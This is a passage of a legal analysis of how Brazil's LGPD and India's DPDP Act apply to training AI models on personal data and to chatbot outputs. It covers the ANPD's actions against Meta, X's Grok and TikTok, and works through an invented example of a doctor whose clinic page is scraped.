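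The ANPD's general study of generative AI is closer to the EDPB's view. The study, published in November 2024 as the third issue of the non-binding *Radar Tecnológico* (Technology Radar) series, warns that scraping the web can collect personal and even sensitive data, and that users disclose personal data in their prompts. It also describes the training data as mathematically present in a trained model, a description the Hamburg Commissioner would reject. On that description, a developer who shares the model may also be sharing personal data.

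### X and Grok

The ANPD was more lenient with the social network X. The agency had been investigating X's training of the chatbot Grok since July 2024, in proceeding 00261.005116/2024-40. X then announced a privacy policy, effective 15 November, under which it would use people's posts and other data for training. The ANPD responded that it might take further measures if it found a risk of significant harm (Agência Brasil, 2024).

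In December the ANPD gave X five days to stop training on the data of users under 18. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024) reports that X also had to disable the data-sharing option for those users, update its privacy policy or help centre, and clarify how its impact assessments applied to Brazil. According to Brownpipe, the ANPD criticised terms of use that allowed X to use content "for any purpose", and told the company to define its purposes and keep private accounts and messages out of the training data. To prove that it had stopped using minors' data, X could submit either technical evidence or a signed declaration. A declaration is weak proof because it doesn't let anyone check what data went into a training run.

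These measures left X free to train on adults' public posts, at least for the time being. The law alone does not explain why Meta got a ban and X did not, since people discuss politics on X at least as much as on Instagram. The more likely explanation is timing. By December the ANPD had already let Meta continue, on condition that adults could opt out and that minors' accounts were excluded, and it asked for something similar from X. Digital Policy Alert dates the decision to 13 December and describes it as part of a continuing investigation, so it did not settle whether X had a valid legal basis. (The ANPD's later action over Grok's sexualised images was a separate matter.)

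### The agency and the TikTok fine

The ANPD has since gained a stronger legal position. The president issued a provisional measure in September 2025 that turned it from an authority into an agency, and Congress converted the measure into Law 15.352 in February 2026. The amended LGPD gives the agency autonomy in its decisions, administration and finances, but it remains linked to the Ministry of Justice. It also places the agency under Brazil's general statute on regulatory agencies. The president appoints its five directors for four-year terms, with the Senate's approval.

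The agency has been slower to make rules about AI than to act against individual companies. The LGPD requires it to consult the public and assess the likely impact before issuing a regulation. ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* (2026) describes a consultation on AI that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, with 15 questions on subjects such as legal bases, people's rights and governance. The consultation is not binding, so developers must still infer what the agency wants largely from its orders to Meta and X.

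The ANPD's draft regulatory agenda for 2027–2028 also includes design standards for digital services that children use, with measures against manipulative features and compulsive use. These standards would implement a separate statute on children's online safety, but they could affect chatbots too. The enforcement priorities that the ANPD (2025) proposed for 2026 and 2027 also include children's data online and data subjects' rights.

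Fines under the LGPD can reach 2% of a company group's annual revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction. This is much less than the GDPR's maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover, and for years the ANPD rarely imposed fines at all. TozziniFreire's *Report on the decisions of the Brazilian Data Protection Authority (ANPD)* counts eight cases that ended in sanctions in 2023 and 2024. Seven were against public bodies, which the LGPD does not allow the agency to fine.

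On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over its handling of minors' data. Fines are limited to R$50 million per infraction, and the agency found five and fined each separately, so the total could have reached R$250 million. The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully or pay a daily fine.

Much of the reasoning in the TikTok case would apply to a chatbot, although the case did not concern AI training. TikTok showed videos to anyone who opened the app, even without an account, and let people register by stating their age. ByteDance argued that it needed the data to perform a contract with its users. ANPD officials rejected this argument in *Relatório de Instrução (Pub) nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026) because minors need a parent or guardian to assist or represent them in making a contract,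 and TikTok had no adequate way of ensuring that. They also held that ByteDance had broken the law by giving too little technical detail to show that its safeguards worked. A chatbot company that lets anyone ask questions without checking their age, or treats its terms of service as a contract with a 15-year-old, is open to similar objections.

The agency fined ByteDance more than five years after the first complaint, in March 2021, and ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's board. A developer that trains a new model every few months may well have retired the model in question by the time such a case ends. Preventive measures like the one against Meta are therefore probably more important for AI training, even though the daily fines are small.

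### The clinic's page under the LGPD

The LGPD applies to the company in the invented example because it offers its chatbot to people in Brazil. Even if it didn't, the law would apply when it copied the clinic's page, because the doctor is in Brazil. The LGPD waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the company cannot safely rely on this rule because the clinic published the page and the doctor may have had little say in it. The company would be in a better position if it had copied the same details from the doctor's own website.

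The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The page contains no sensitive data, so the company avoids the most serious objection that Meta faced. It still has to consider that the details were made public to help patients find a doctor, which is a different purpose from training a language model. The LGPD permits a new purpose if it is legitimate and specific, but after the ANPD's criticism of X's terms, the company should be able to say more precisely than X did what it is training the model to do.

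Meta notified its users, but the company has no easy way to notify everyone named on the pages it copies. The LGPD requires it to make information clear and easy to find but, unlike the GDPR, does not expressly require it to notify each person whose data it obtained from other sources. The agency would probably expect at least a prominent public notice and an opt-out form that the doctor can use without opening an account. If the company provides both, the copying and training are probably lawful. The Meta and X cases are only an indirect guide because both companies were training on posts from their own platforms.

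If the agency ruled the training unlawful, the doctor could demand that the company delete the copied page from its dataset. It is less clear whether the company would also have to remove the page from the trained model. Article 16 requires companies to delete personal data once processing has ended, including when the agency has ordered it to end, but only within the "technical limits" of their activities. A developer would certainly argue that removing one page from a model's weights is beyond those limits. The GDPR's right to erasure has no such wording, so although the doctor would have little chance of forcing a retraining in Europe, the chances are probably worse in Brazil.

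## Brazil: Grok and the rule that outputs are personal data

The ANPD's 2024 orders concerned the data used to train models, but in January 2026 the agency turned to their outputs. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could now generate and edit pictures, and users were asking it to sexualise photographs of real people. C-Level Folha's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026) reports that within days they had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Erika Hilton, a federal deputy, complained to the ANPD, as did Idec, Instituto Alana (a children's rights group) and the digital policy secretariat in the president's communications office.

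On 20 January the agency's inspection officials signed Technical Note 1/2026, which argued that synthetic content about an identifiable person is personal data, so generating it counts as processing (ANPD, 2026). Pictures prompted the note, but this claim also covers any sentence in which a chatbot names somebody. A technical note is a staff analysis that proposes a course of action to superiors. It is not a regulation or a final ruling.

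### The inspectors' tests

Inspectors tested the free versions of Grok between 9 and 16 January, starting before Hilton's complaint arrived. They used photographs of a colleague and no images of children. When they used a text prompt to request a nude image of a particular person, Grok produced one but blurred it, blocked the download and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded a real photograph, Grok changed the person's clothes and put them in a sexualised setting.

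The safeguards therefore failed where private people most need them. A model may be able to depict a celebrity from its training data, but a user who wants a fake picture of a neighbour usually has to supply a photograph.

The tests showed that Grok would do this but did not measure how often it did. For the scale of the problem, the officials relied on press reports, including an estimate that Grok had created one sexualised image a minute over 24 hours. They contrasted this with X's statements during the separate inspection of Grok's training, where its security team had rated the general risks as minimal. X had also described safeguards against memorisation, invented answers and attacks that try to reconstruct training data, but these covered only text.

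### The argument, from definition to responsibility

Article 5 of the LGPD defines personal data as information related to an identified or identifiable person. It does not require the information to have existed before the company processed it. The ANPD concluded that synthetic content is personal data whenever it refers to such a person, directly or indirectly. The same article defines processing as any operation carried out with personal data, and lists production among its examples. A company whose model generates a fake photograph of an identifiable woman is therefore processing her personal data, even though the scene never took place.

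The company therefore needs a legal basis for the output as well as for the photograph the user uploaded. According to the ANPD, if generating the content involves biometric data, the output is sensitive data. The company must then rely on one of the few bases in Article 11, which do not include legitimate interests.

The officials found no basis in Article 11 for what Grok was doing. They did not go through the article's list of legal bases, but the people in the pictures had not consented, and the other bases, such as medical care or a legal duty, have nothing to do with sexualised images.

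They also found a breach of purpose limitation, because people had not published their photographs for use in making sexual content. Article 7 of the LGPD waives the consent requirement for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the ANPD held that the new use still had to be compatible with the original one. This reasoning also protects people without an account on X, because a user can upload a picture of anyone.

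The ANPD relied partly on X's own rules, which since 2019 and 2020 had banned intimate images made without consent and sexual images of minors, including computer-generated ones. It reasoned that X had led people to expect that it would not use their photographs in this way, and then offered a tool that did. The ANPD treated this as contradictory conduct that breached the LGPD's duty of good faith. This part of the argument is probably the hardest to apply to other companies, since a company could avoid it by promising less.

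The last premise concerns responsibility. A user chooses the photograph and writes the prompt, but the ANPD noted that the harmful picture exists only because the model processes personal data. X deliberately built that function into its network, so it could not present itself as a neutral carrier. Articles 46 and 49 require companies to build protection into their systems from the design stage, and the ANPD expected X's safeguards to match the risk. It expected stronger safeguards for children, because Article 14 requires that the processing of children's data serve their best interest, and app stores rated the Grok app as suitable from the age of 12.

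The ANPD placed this duty on whoever offers, integrates and operates the system. If it applied the same reasoning to a company that puts another developer's model on its own site, such as an airline with a chatbot, the company could not defend itself merely by saying that it had not trained the model.

### The orders to X

On the day officials signed the note, MPF, Senacon and ANPD sent X a joint recommendation. (The MPF is the federal prosecution service, and Senacon is the government's consumer secretariat.) They asked for five measures:

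- Stop Grok at once from generating sexualised images, video or audio of minors, or of identifiable adults without their authorisation, in every version of the product.
- Set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X.
- Enforce X's existing rules by suspending the accounts involved, and report on this every month.
- Give people an accessible way to exercise their rights and report synthetic content that depicts them.
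- Prepare a data protection impact assessment for the editing of real photographs, video and audio.

The impact assessment had to name the controller and any processors, and state the legal basis, where the data came from, how long X would process them and what risk would remain after X's safeguards. X had until 27 January to confirm the first measure and give a timetable for the others.

The three bodies also anticipated a defence under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute, which makes a platform liable for what its users post only if it ignores a court order to remove it. The bodies doubted that this rule protected X, because the pictures came from an interaction between the user's prompt and X's own tool, which made X a co-author. In any case, the Supreme Court had since declared the rule partly unconstitutional and imposed a special duty of care for serious crimes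 against women and children.

X reported what it had done, and on 11 February the three bodies found it insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, X had supplied no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring to show that its measures worked, and preliminary tests suggested that Grok was still producing the content. The ANPD and Senacon, which had earlier only recommended the safeguards, now ordered X to implement them immediately and to document their effectiveness within five working days. The MPF required monthly reports with figures on removals and suspended accounts. X risked fines and court action if it failed to comply.

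Figueiredo (2026), in *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, reported on 20 April that the ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision by the end of June. By then, most of the evidence X had submitted consisted of its own statements. The timetable appears to have slipped, since the ANPD still described Grok as under inspection in late August and there is no sign of a published decision or a fine since. Also in August, the ANPD closed a much older case with its fine against ByteDance and a compliance plan for TikTok.

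*Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported in June on an investigation that found Grok still generating and hosting pornographic fakes of celebrities and female politicians. The February orders are the firmest result of the case so far. They bind X but rest on provisional findings, and neither the ANPD's board nor a court has yet endorsed the technical note's reasoning in a final decision.

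### Are synthetic images biometric data?

The premise about biometrics is probably the weakest. In *The Grok case in Brazil*, Moraes asks whether synthetic images are now biometric data, and expects the note's interpretations to matter beyond this case. The LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive when they are linked to a person, but does not define them. Under the GDPR's definition, a photograph counts as biometric data only after specific technical processing that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person, such as when a phone measures a face to unlock the screen.

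An image generator has to preserve the features that make a face recognisable, but it does not need to identify the person. Under a narrow definition that covers only data used for identification, Grok handles photographs rather than biometric data. Under a wider one, any system that captures a face well enough to reproduce it uses biometric data, whatever its purpose. The officials did not say which definition they used. They wrote only that the result is sensitive when the activity involves biometric data, and then treated the data in the Grok case as sensitive.

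A later study by the agency's staff, which does not express an official position, comes closer to the narrow definition. *Deepfakes* (Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes facial, vocal and behavioural patterns as biometric when a company processes them to identify, authenticate or single out a person. "Single out" could support a broader reading, since a fake picture of one particular woman does single her out. But elsewhere the study, too, makes Article 11 depend on whether images or voices are "treated as biometric data".

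The ANPD could have another basis for applying Article 11, because the LGPD also treats data about a person's sex life as sensitive. X might object that a fake picture reveals nothing about anyone's sex life, but that objection looks weak because viewers who believe the picture is real will draw conclusions about the person's sex life. The note does not develop this point.

Even if both routes failed, X would gain little. It could invoke legitimate interests under Article 7, but it would still have to respect people's expectations, and it is hard to imagine sexualising a stranger passing the balancing test. Purpose limitation and the duty to prevent harm apply whether or not the data is sensitive. The biometric question matters much more for harmless uses. If every generated likeness were sensitive data, a company would need specific consent from a politician before its model could draw them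 giving a speech.

### Who answers for the prompt?

The companies behind Grok blame its users. C-Level Folha reported that when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the tool in November 2026, the company replied that people who made such images had broken its terms of service. xAI, which develops Grok, had already sued one user in Texas, according to *xAI processa acusado de usar Grok para gerar imagens sexualizadas de menores* (Gonçalves, 2026).

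Brazilian law gives this defence some support. Under Article 43 of the LGPD, a company does not have to pay damages if it proves that the harm was exclusively the fault of the data subject or a third party. A company will struggle to show that its users alone were at fault if it offers a function that makes abuse easy, knows that people are abusing it and fails to block them. The defence would be stronger if the company had good filters and a user spent hours defeating them. The ANPD's test of proportionate safeguards allows for that distinction.

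A harder objection is that the rule is too broad. If every output about an identifiable person is processing, a chatbot needs a legal basis even for true and useful answers. Legitimate interests may cover a summary of a minister's career. But an answer that mentions the minister's religion contains sensitive data, and Article 11 has no exception for facts that the minister has made public. The LGPD exempts purely journalistic, artistic and academic work, but a general chatbot's answers rarely qualify.

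This difficulty comes from the statute more than from the note. A search engine or an online encyclopedia already processes personal data when it displays such facts, and the ANPD has only confirmed that generating them also counts as processing. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by having a model rewrite a database entry instead of displaying it. Italy's data protection authority has likewise warned that generating content from people's real voices or images may breach the GDPR. Still, until the ANPD or the courts accommodate ordinary answers about public figures, much depends on which cases the agency chooses to pursue.

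### The separate duty to block intimate content

On 20 May 2026 the government issued two decrees that deal with part of the problem more directly. Decree 12.976, on violence against women online, forbids using AI, or any other technology that alters a victim's image or voice, to generate or modify intimate content about another person. Alkmin and colleagues explain that it also requires providers of AI-based services to have safeguards that identify and block such requests. Decree 12.975 adds general duties for online services, such as offering complaint channels and acting on notices of criminal content. The ANPD enforces both decrees.

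These duties are separate from the LGPD's. Under the LGPD, the ANPD has to ask whose data a company is processing, for what purpose and on what legal basis. Under Decree 12.976, it can simply ask whether the service produces intimate content about other people and what the company does to prevent it, without deciding whether a face is biometric data. But the decree covers only such intimate content, while the LGPD covers everything a chatbot produces about an identifiable person.

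The possible penalties also differ. The new enforcement rule refers to the Marco Civil, which allows fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, compared with 2% under the LGPD. It is uncertain whether the higher fines apply to every duty in the decrees, because the Marco Civil imposes them for breaches of its own privacy provisions, and a Brazilian decree can implement a statute but cannot create wholly new obligations.

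In August the agency began to check how companies were preparing. The ANPD (2026) planned to question the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, as well as the Apple and Google app stores. These were the eight most widely used chatbots except Grok, which the agency left out only because it was already inspecting it. The app stores had to supply download figures and contact details for other apps that can produce intimate fakes, including some made solely for that purpose. In a second phase, the agency planned to question the makers of apps that together accounted for at least 95% of these downloads in Brazil between April and July.

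Each AI company had ten working days to say whether its product could generate or alter intimate content about other people. If so, the company had to explain how and by when it would stop this, and how it would verify the result. If not, it had to describe the filters that prevented this. The agency preferred a "yes" or "no" with a brief justification, though companies could attach evidence. It did not plan to examine individual complaints.

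This monitoring is a survey of safeguards, not an accusation. Companies that ignored the questions, or whose answers suggested a breach, could face an inspection or a penalty later. The main weakness, as in the Grok case, is that the companies' short answers are largely self-declaration. The inspectors learned more from using Grok for a week than from X's assurances, and they would probably also learn more from using the other seven chatbots than from the companies' answers.

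The agency planned to finish its survey by November. On 27 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that the ANPD, the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards as reports of child sexual exploitation rose. It is unclear whether the agency had completed the survey by then.

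### A false sentence about the doctor

In the invented example, the chatbot's sentence about a suspension identifies the doctor, so it is personal data under the ANPD's definition, and the company processed the doctor's data by generating it. This applies even though the claim is false and consists of words. The ANPD included language among the things a model can simulate about a person and noted that plausible outputs may not correspond to any fact.

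The rest of the Grok argument applies less well to the doctor's case. A sentence contains no biometric data, and the LGPD does not list professional suspensions as sensitive data, so the company can invoke legitimate interests as its legal basis. It has a legitimate interest in answering questions about doctors, but little in giving false answers. Purpose limitation helps the doctor more if the model drew on the clinic's page, which the clinic published to help patients find it, than if the model made up the claim without using the page.

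The more natural argument is that the data are inaccurate, as noyb argued in its European complaints. The LGPD supports this argument almost as directly as the GDPR does. Article 6 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 18 gives people a right to have incorrect data corrected. The argument fits the doctor's case, where the falsehood is the whole injury. The ANPD did not rely on it against X, probably because it does not address the harm of a sexualised fake. Labelling the picture as false would correct the record but would not undo the humiliation.

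The Grok note adds a duty to act before anyone complains. The ANPD expects a company to anticipate harm and build in safeguards. A right of correction helps only after the doctor has discovered the answer, and patients may have read it by then. The company would also find it harder to blame the user, who asked an ordinary question and broke no rule.

How much the company has to do is less certain. No developer can prevent every false statement about every person, and the ANPD asks for safeguards proportionate to the risk. One could reasonably expect the company to take special care with accusations of crime or misconduct, for example by having the chatbot search for a source before repeating one. Once the doctor complains, the company should at least block the claim reliably. It should also offer a complaint form that works without an account, like the channel the authorities demanded from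 X.

That is close to the likely result in Europe, and just as untested. The ANPD limited the Grok inspection to sexualised content and kept it separate from the inspection of Grok's training, so even a final decision against X would not directly settle the doctor's case. Decree 12.976 doesn't help the doctor either, because the sentence is not intimate content.

Under the same rule, the chatbot's explanation of the diagnosis in the hospital letter that the resident pasted in is also health data about the resident. Specific consent could cover using this data for training, but the default setting does not amount to consent, just as it does not under the GDPR. Article 18 lets people demand the deletion of data that a company processed with their consent or in breach of the law. The resident can therefore demand the deletion of the letter, the chatbot's answer and any copy of either in a training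 set. If the company has already trained a model on them, it can again cite the "technical limits" in Article 16.

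## India: training on public web data

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* excludes much public data altogether, whereas in Brazil a company still needs a legal basis to train on a public web page. Section 3(c)(ii), due to take effect with most of the Act in May 2027, excludes personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the data subject. It also excludes data that somebody else published because of an obligation under "any law for the time being in force in India". The Act's only illustration of these exclusions is a blogger who puts her own personal data on social media.

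The Act doesn't require a developer that trains on excluded data to have a legal basis or to notify anyone. The people concerned cannot use the Act to demand access or deletion. The exclusion covers diagnoses as well as phone numbers, because the Act has no separate category of sensitive data. The GDPR has no such general exclusion.

Whether the Act covers personal data on the public web depends on how the data became public, not on whether someone can find them online, as the business advisory publication India Briefing points out. The Act still covers what other people post about a person on blogs, social media and directories, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*. Some lawyers read the law too broadly and conclude that developers may scrape the Indian web freely. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies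 according to India's new data framework*, for example, places datasets scraped from public web pages and profiles beyond the Act.

If the exclusion doesn't apply, section 4 permits processing only with consent or for the "certain legitimate uses" listed in section 7. These include medical emergencies, state benefits, employment, and data that people voluntarily gave the controller for a particular purpose. Despite the similar name, they have little in common with the GDPR's legitimate interests. None of them covers a crawler that copies strangers' data, so the developer would need consent from people it usually cannot find. Indian law is therefore more lenient than the GDPR on public data that falls within the exclusion, and stricter on the rest.

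### Four web pages

A developer cannot treat a whole post as excluded from the Act just because its author published it. Suppose a woman writes in a public post that she has moved to Pune and that her brother has diabetes. The Act doesn't cover her move, because she made it public herself, but it still covers her brother's diagnosis, which is his personal data and which he didn't publish.

There is also some doubt about posts that are public only because of a platform's default setting. Darugar and Rajkotwala's *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* (2026) proposes that India's data protection board ask whether the person made a meaningful choice. This would be fairer to users, but the Act's wording gives it only modest support. The GDPR's exception for sensitive data requires the person to have "manifestly" made the data public, and the Indian provision has no equivalent word.

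The second page is a friend's post, with a photograph of the woman at her birthday party, her name and her age. The friend is not the data subject and has no legal duty to publish the picture, so the Act applies unless the woman "caused" the publication. She clearly did if she asked the friend to post it. It is much less clear that she did so by smiling at the camera. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum criticises the Act for not defining the word and leaving open whether a passive role is enough, or whether the person must have intended the result. The narrow reading seems better, since otherwise the exclusion would extend to almost anyone who lets a friend take a picture. (The Act separately exempts what individuals do for personal purposes, which protects the friend but should not protect a company that copies the post.)

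If Indian law requires a company registry to publish directors' names, India's data protection law doesn't cover those names, whatever the directors want. India Briefing gives court records and regulatory disclosures as further examples. The obligation to publish must come from Indian law and cover the data in question. An Indian director of a British company appears in the British register under British law, so that entry doesn't qualify unless the director caused its publication. A home address that an official uploads by mistake doesn't qualify under this rule either, because the law didn't require its publication.

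The Act applies in full to a hospital's patient list that somebody has leaked on a forum, because the patients did not publish it and no law required anyone to publish it. If a patient has put her phone number on her own website, the Act may exclude the number, but it still covers the fact that she was a patient.

An ordinary web crawl contains all four kinds of page. The crawler can record the address it copied from, but it can't reliably tell whether a person in a photograph wanted it online. India Briefing advises companies to record the source of their data and their reason for treating it as excluded. Companies can do this easily for a court archive or a government register, but it is nearly impossible for a general crawl.

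### When data are copied, combined or inferred

A commercial website that copies the company register has no obligation to publish the directors' names. The exclusion probably still covers those names, because it applies to data that somebody made public in the required way, not to a particular copy. But a developer that has only the copy may struggle to prove where the data came from.

The question is harder if the woman deletes her post after the crawler has copied it. The developer will argue that she did make the data public and that deleting the post later doesn't change that. She could reply that the data are no longer "publicly available". The Future of Privacy Forum raised this problem in 2024, and according to Darugar and Rajkotwala, the detailed rules that the government issued in November 2025 did not address it. The developer probably has the better argument about a copy it already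 holds. Its argument is weaker if it copies the post from an archive after she has deleted it.

Combining data does not seem to change whether the Act applies to them. India Briefing notes that nothing in the Act expressly ends the exclusion when a company aggregates public data, builds profiles from them or trains AI on them. Darugar and Rajkotwala accept this for wholly excluded data but argue that the Act still applies to the rest of a mixed dataset, so a company cannot justify using a leaked list by combining it with a large set of public posts.

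A model might infer from the woman's posts about meals and pharmacies that she has diabetes, although she never said so. The Act defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual, and its definition of data includes opinions, so the inference is new personal data about her. Since she published only the clues, the better reading is that the Act covers the inference. A company could object that this reading undermines the exclusion, because every profile consists of inferences, but the posts themselves stay excluded and only the diagnosis needs a legal basis.

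### Ministers and the text of the Act

Ministers have described the law as stricter than it looks. Darugar and Rajkotwala report that in August 2024 the junior IT minister told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that people who scrape publicly available user data must comply with the Act, including its consent rules. A 2025 answer to the Rajya Sabha again listed "web scraping of publicly available user data" among the activities that require compliance. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* calls these mixed signals. The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the lower house in December 2025 that the Act covered AI apps and models.

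The ministers' statements are correct about the friend's post and the leaked list. If they meant that scraping the woman's own post requires consent, they are wrong about that post. A minister's answer cannot override an exclusion that Parliament enacted. The statements may still matter in practice, because a cautious company will hesitate to rely on an exclusion that the responsible ministry appears not to recognise.

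### The industry's request for an exemption

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, asked the government to let AI companies use publicly available personal data for training and fine-tuning. It argued that the companies have no practical way to verify whether people shared all of this data voluntarily (Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules*, 2025). It also said that data published under a legal duty may resurface elsewhere long afterwards, and that the restrictions would hurt startups most (Rediff's *DPDP Act & AI*). IAMAI wanted an amendment to the DPDP Act and an exemption until Parliament passed it (The Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use*).

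IAMAI acknowledged in its submission, quoted in Storyboard18's *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*, that two of its members, the telecoms company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, had "divergent views". The quoted sentence does not explain what they objected to. Both companies have valuable content or data of their own, so they may have less to gain from free access to everyone else's, but this is a guess.

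IAMAI had said that developers in the United States and China faced fewer restrictions than those in India. Bansal (2025) writes in *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act's Exemption For AI Training* that presenting the matter as national competitiveness "avoids deeper questions". The NALSAR Tech Law Forum thinks the existing exclusion is already too broad, since it treats all public disclosures as equivalent and could let companies use data for purposes unrelated to why people shared it. Darugar and Rajkotwala add a constitutional argument based on *Puttaswamy*, in which India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy that people do not lose merely because others can see the information. They concede that a regulator must still apply the exclusion unless a court strikes it down or narrows it.

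The association is right that the test is hard to apply in practice. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal gray zone* (2025) cites policy experts who also consider it extremely hard to apply to mixed datasets. But an exemption for all publicly available data would cover the leaked patient list, even though the patients clearly didn't choose to publish their data. A narrower solution would permit training on public data with safeguards, such as filtering out leaked material and letting people opt out. This would resemble the legitimate interests basis, which India's Parliament left out of the Act.

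The government has so far neither granted nor clearly refused the request. In November 2025 a committee appointed by the IT ministry published the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which cite a news report on IAMAI's submission. The committee said that the Act governs the use of personal data without consent to train AI models. It listed the scope of the exemption for public data among several unsettled questions, some of which it said might require legislation, and recommended a detailed review. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, still described amendments on data protection as only a recommendation.

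Later announcements have mostly dealt with other matters. A 2026 government order to remove difficulties in the Act concerns data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026). A handbook that the ministry launched on 31 October helps institutions share data for AI training through contracts, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards (Business Standard, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). It may help a hospital share records with a developer, but it does little for a company that crawls the web. Vaishnaw also promised a consultation paper on AI within a month of 8 October. The ministry had not released it by 6 December and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments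 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). It is unclear whether the paper will cover personal data.

The government may be able to give IAMAI what it wants without going through Parliament. Section 17(5) allows it to declare, within five years of the Act's commencement, that any provision of the Act does not apply to a class of controllers. A separate power to relieve startups of certain duties would not be enough, because it does not cover the consent requirement. The Supreme Court is considering a challenge to the Act's exemptions (Anandan, 2026, *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*), so an exemption for AI developers might not last.

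### Could commercial training count as research?

Section 17(2)(b) also exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The controller must not use the data to take "any decision specific to a Data Principal", and must follow government standards. Those standards are in a schedule to the 2025 rules, according to EY (2025). Unlike the exclusion for public data, this exemption does not depend on who published the data. If commercial training qualified, a developer could use the friend's post, and perhaps the leaked list, without anyone's consent.

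Unlike the research basis in Brazil's law, the Act's exemption is not reserved for universities or charities. In 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum considered it unclear whether private companies could use the exemption. Darugar and Rajkotwala think they can in principle, but that most commercial training will not meet its conditions.

The first obstacle is that training a chatbot may not count as "research". Comparing two training methods and publishing the results is research by any ordinary definition, but a company that trains the next version of its chatbot is mainly developing a product. If all product development counted as research, the exemption would undo much of the Act.

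The condition about decisions is harder to interpret. A developer can argue that training makes no decision about anyone because it only adjusts weights. Darugar and Rajkotwala reply that systems which profile, rank or recommend people influence decisions even if a human makes the final choice, and that the exemption should not cover training if the developer foresees and intends such uses. Their reading is convincing for a model built to screen job applicants, but much less so for a translation model, which may learn from someone's blog without ever being used to judge its author.

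A general chatbot falls between these cases. Its developer may not have built it to assess people, but knows that users will ask it whether to hire a candidate or trust a tradesman. Even if a court accepted that the training was research, answering customers' questions afterwards is not research. The exemption could therefore protect experiments and academic models, but it is a poor basis for a commercial chatbot. The GDPR also makes allowances for research, but it requires safeguards and doesn't exempt the processing entirely.

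### Models trained outside India

The Act applies to processing within India, and to processing abroad only if it is "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. Both the GDPR and Brazil's law cover more processing abroad. An earlier Indian bill, withdrawn in 2022, would have covered foreign companies that profile people in India. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that without this profiling rule, a foreign developer that offers nothing in India may scrape data about people there without any duty under the Act, even if the Act does not otherwise exclude the data.

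If a Canadian company trains a model on Indian forum posts and sells it only in Canada, the Act does not apply, however many Indians appear in the dataset. If the company already has a chatbot with Indian users and trains the chatbot's successor in Canada, the Act almost certainly applies, because the training serves a product that the company offers in India.

The Act is harder to apply if the company trains the model for Canada and decides two years later to sell it in India as well. The company was offering nothing in India when it copied the posts, so the copying was arguably outside the Act, and a later business decision should not make it unlawful. But the words "in connection with any activity related to" are very loose and could cover the training, since the Indian product could not exist without it. The first view seems fairer, because a company should be able to tell whether a law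 applies to what it is doing at the time.

But even on that view, a company that enters the Indian market needs a legal basis for any covered data that it still keeps and uses for its service there. If the model's weights contain personal data, running the model is a further use of that data. The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB over whether weights contain personal data could therefore determine how much a foreign model's earlier training matters in India.

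If the Canadian company instead publishes the model's weights and an Indian business runs them on its own servers, the Act covers the business, because it is processing data in India. The Act may not cover the Canadian company, which chose the training data. Even if the Act does apply to the company, the Indian authorities may find it hard to enforce a penalty. Chambers notes this difficulty in its guide for lawyers, with regard to foreign companies that have no real presence in India.

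Section 17(1)(d) of the Act exempts a business based in India from most of the duties when it processes the data of people outside the country under a contract with a foreign company. For example, an Indian firm that labels American posts for an American developer would still have to keep the data secure but would not need the posters' consent.

### The clinic's page in India

The company in the invented example offers its chatbot to people in India, so the Act covers its crawling and training abroad. The clinic published the page, but if the doctor wrote the entry or asked the clinic to put it online, the doctor probably caused the data to become public, and the company may copy the page and train on it without restriction under the Act. The company may also do so if Indian law required the clinic to publish these details. If the clinic took them from its staff records, the exclusion probably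 doesn't apply, and the company needs consent that it does not have. It can't rely on the employment ground in section 7 because it is not the doctor's employer.

The page looks the same in both cases, so the company cannot tell them apart. Under the GDPR, how the page came about would matter much less, because the company could probably rely on legitimate interests either way.

The doctor's remedies are weak even if the training was unlawful. Section 12 gives people a right to correction and deletion only if they consented to the processing, so a company that scraped the page without asking would not have to honour a deletion request. The doctor can still complain to the company that it had no legal ground for the processing, and then to the data protection board, which can issue directions and impose penalties once the relevant provisions are in force.

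The false statement about a suspension is not excluded, because neither the doctor nor anyone with a legal duty to publish it made it public. The doctor again has no right of correction under section 12. Section 8(3) supports a better argument. It requires a controller to ensure that personal data are accurate if somebody is likely to use them to make a decision affecting the data subject. A patient who avoids the doctor because of the chatbot's answer has arguably made such a decision.

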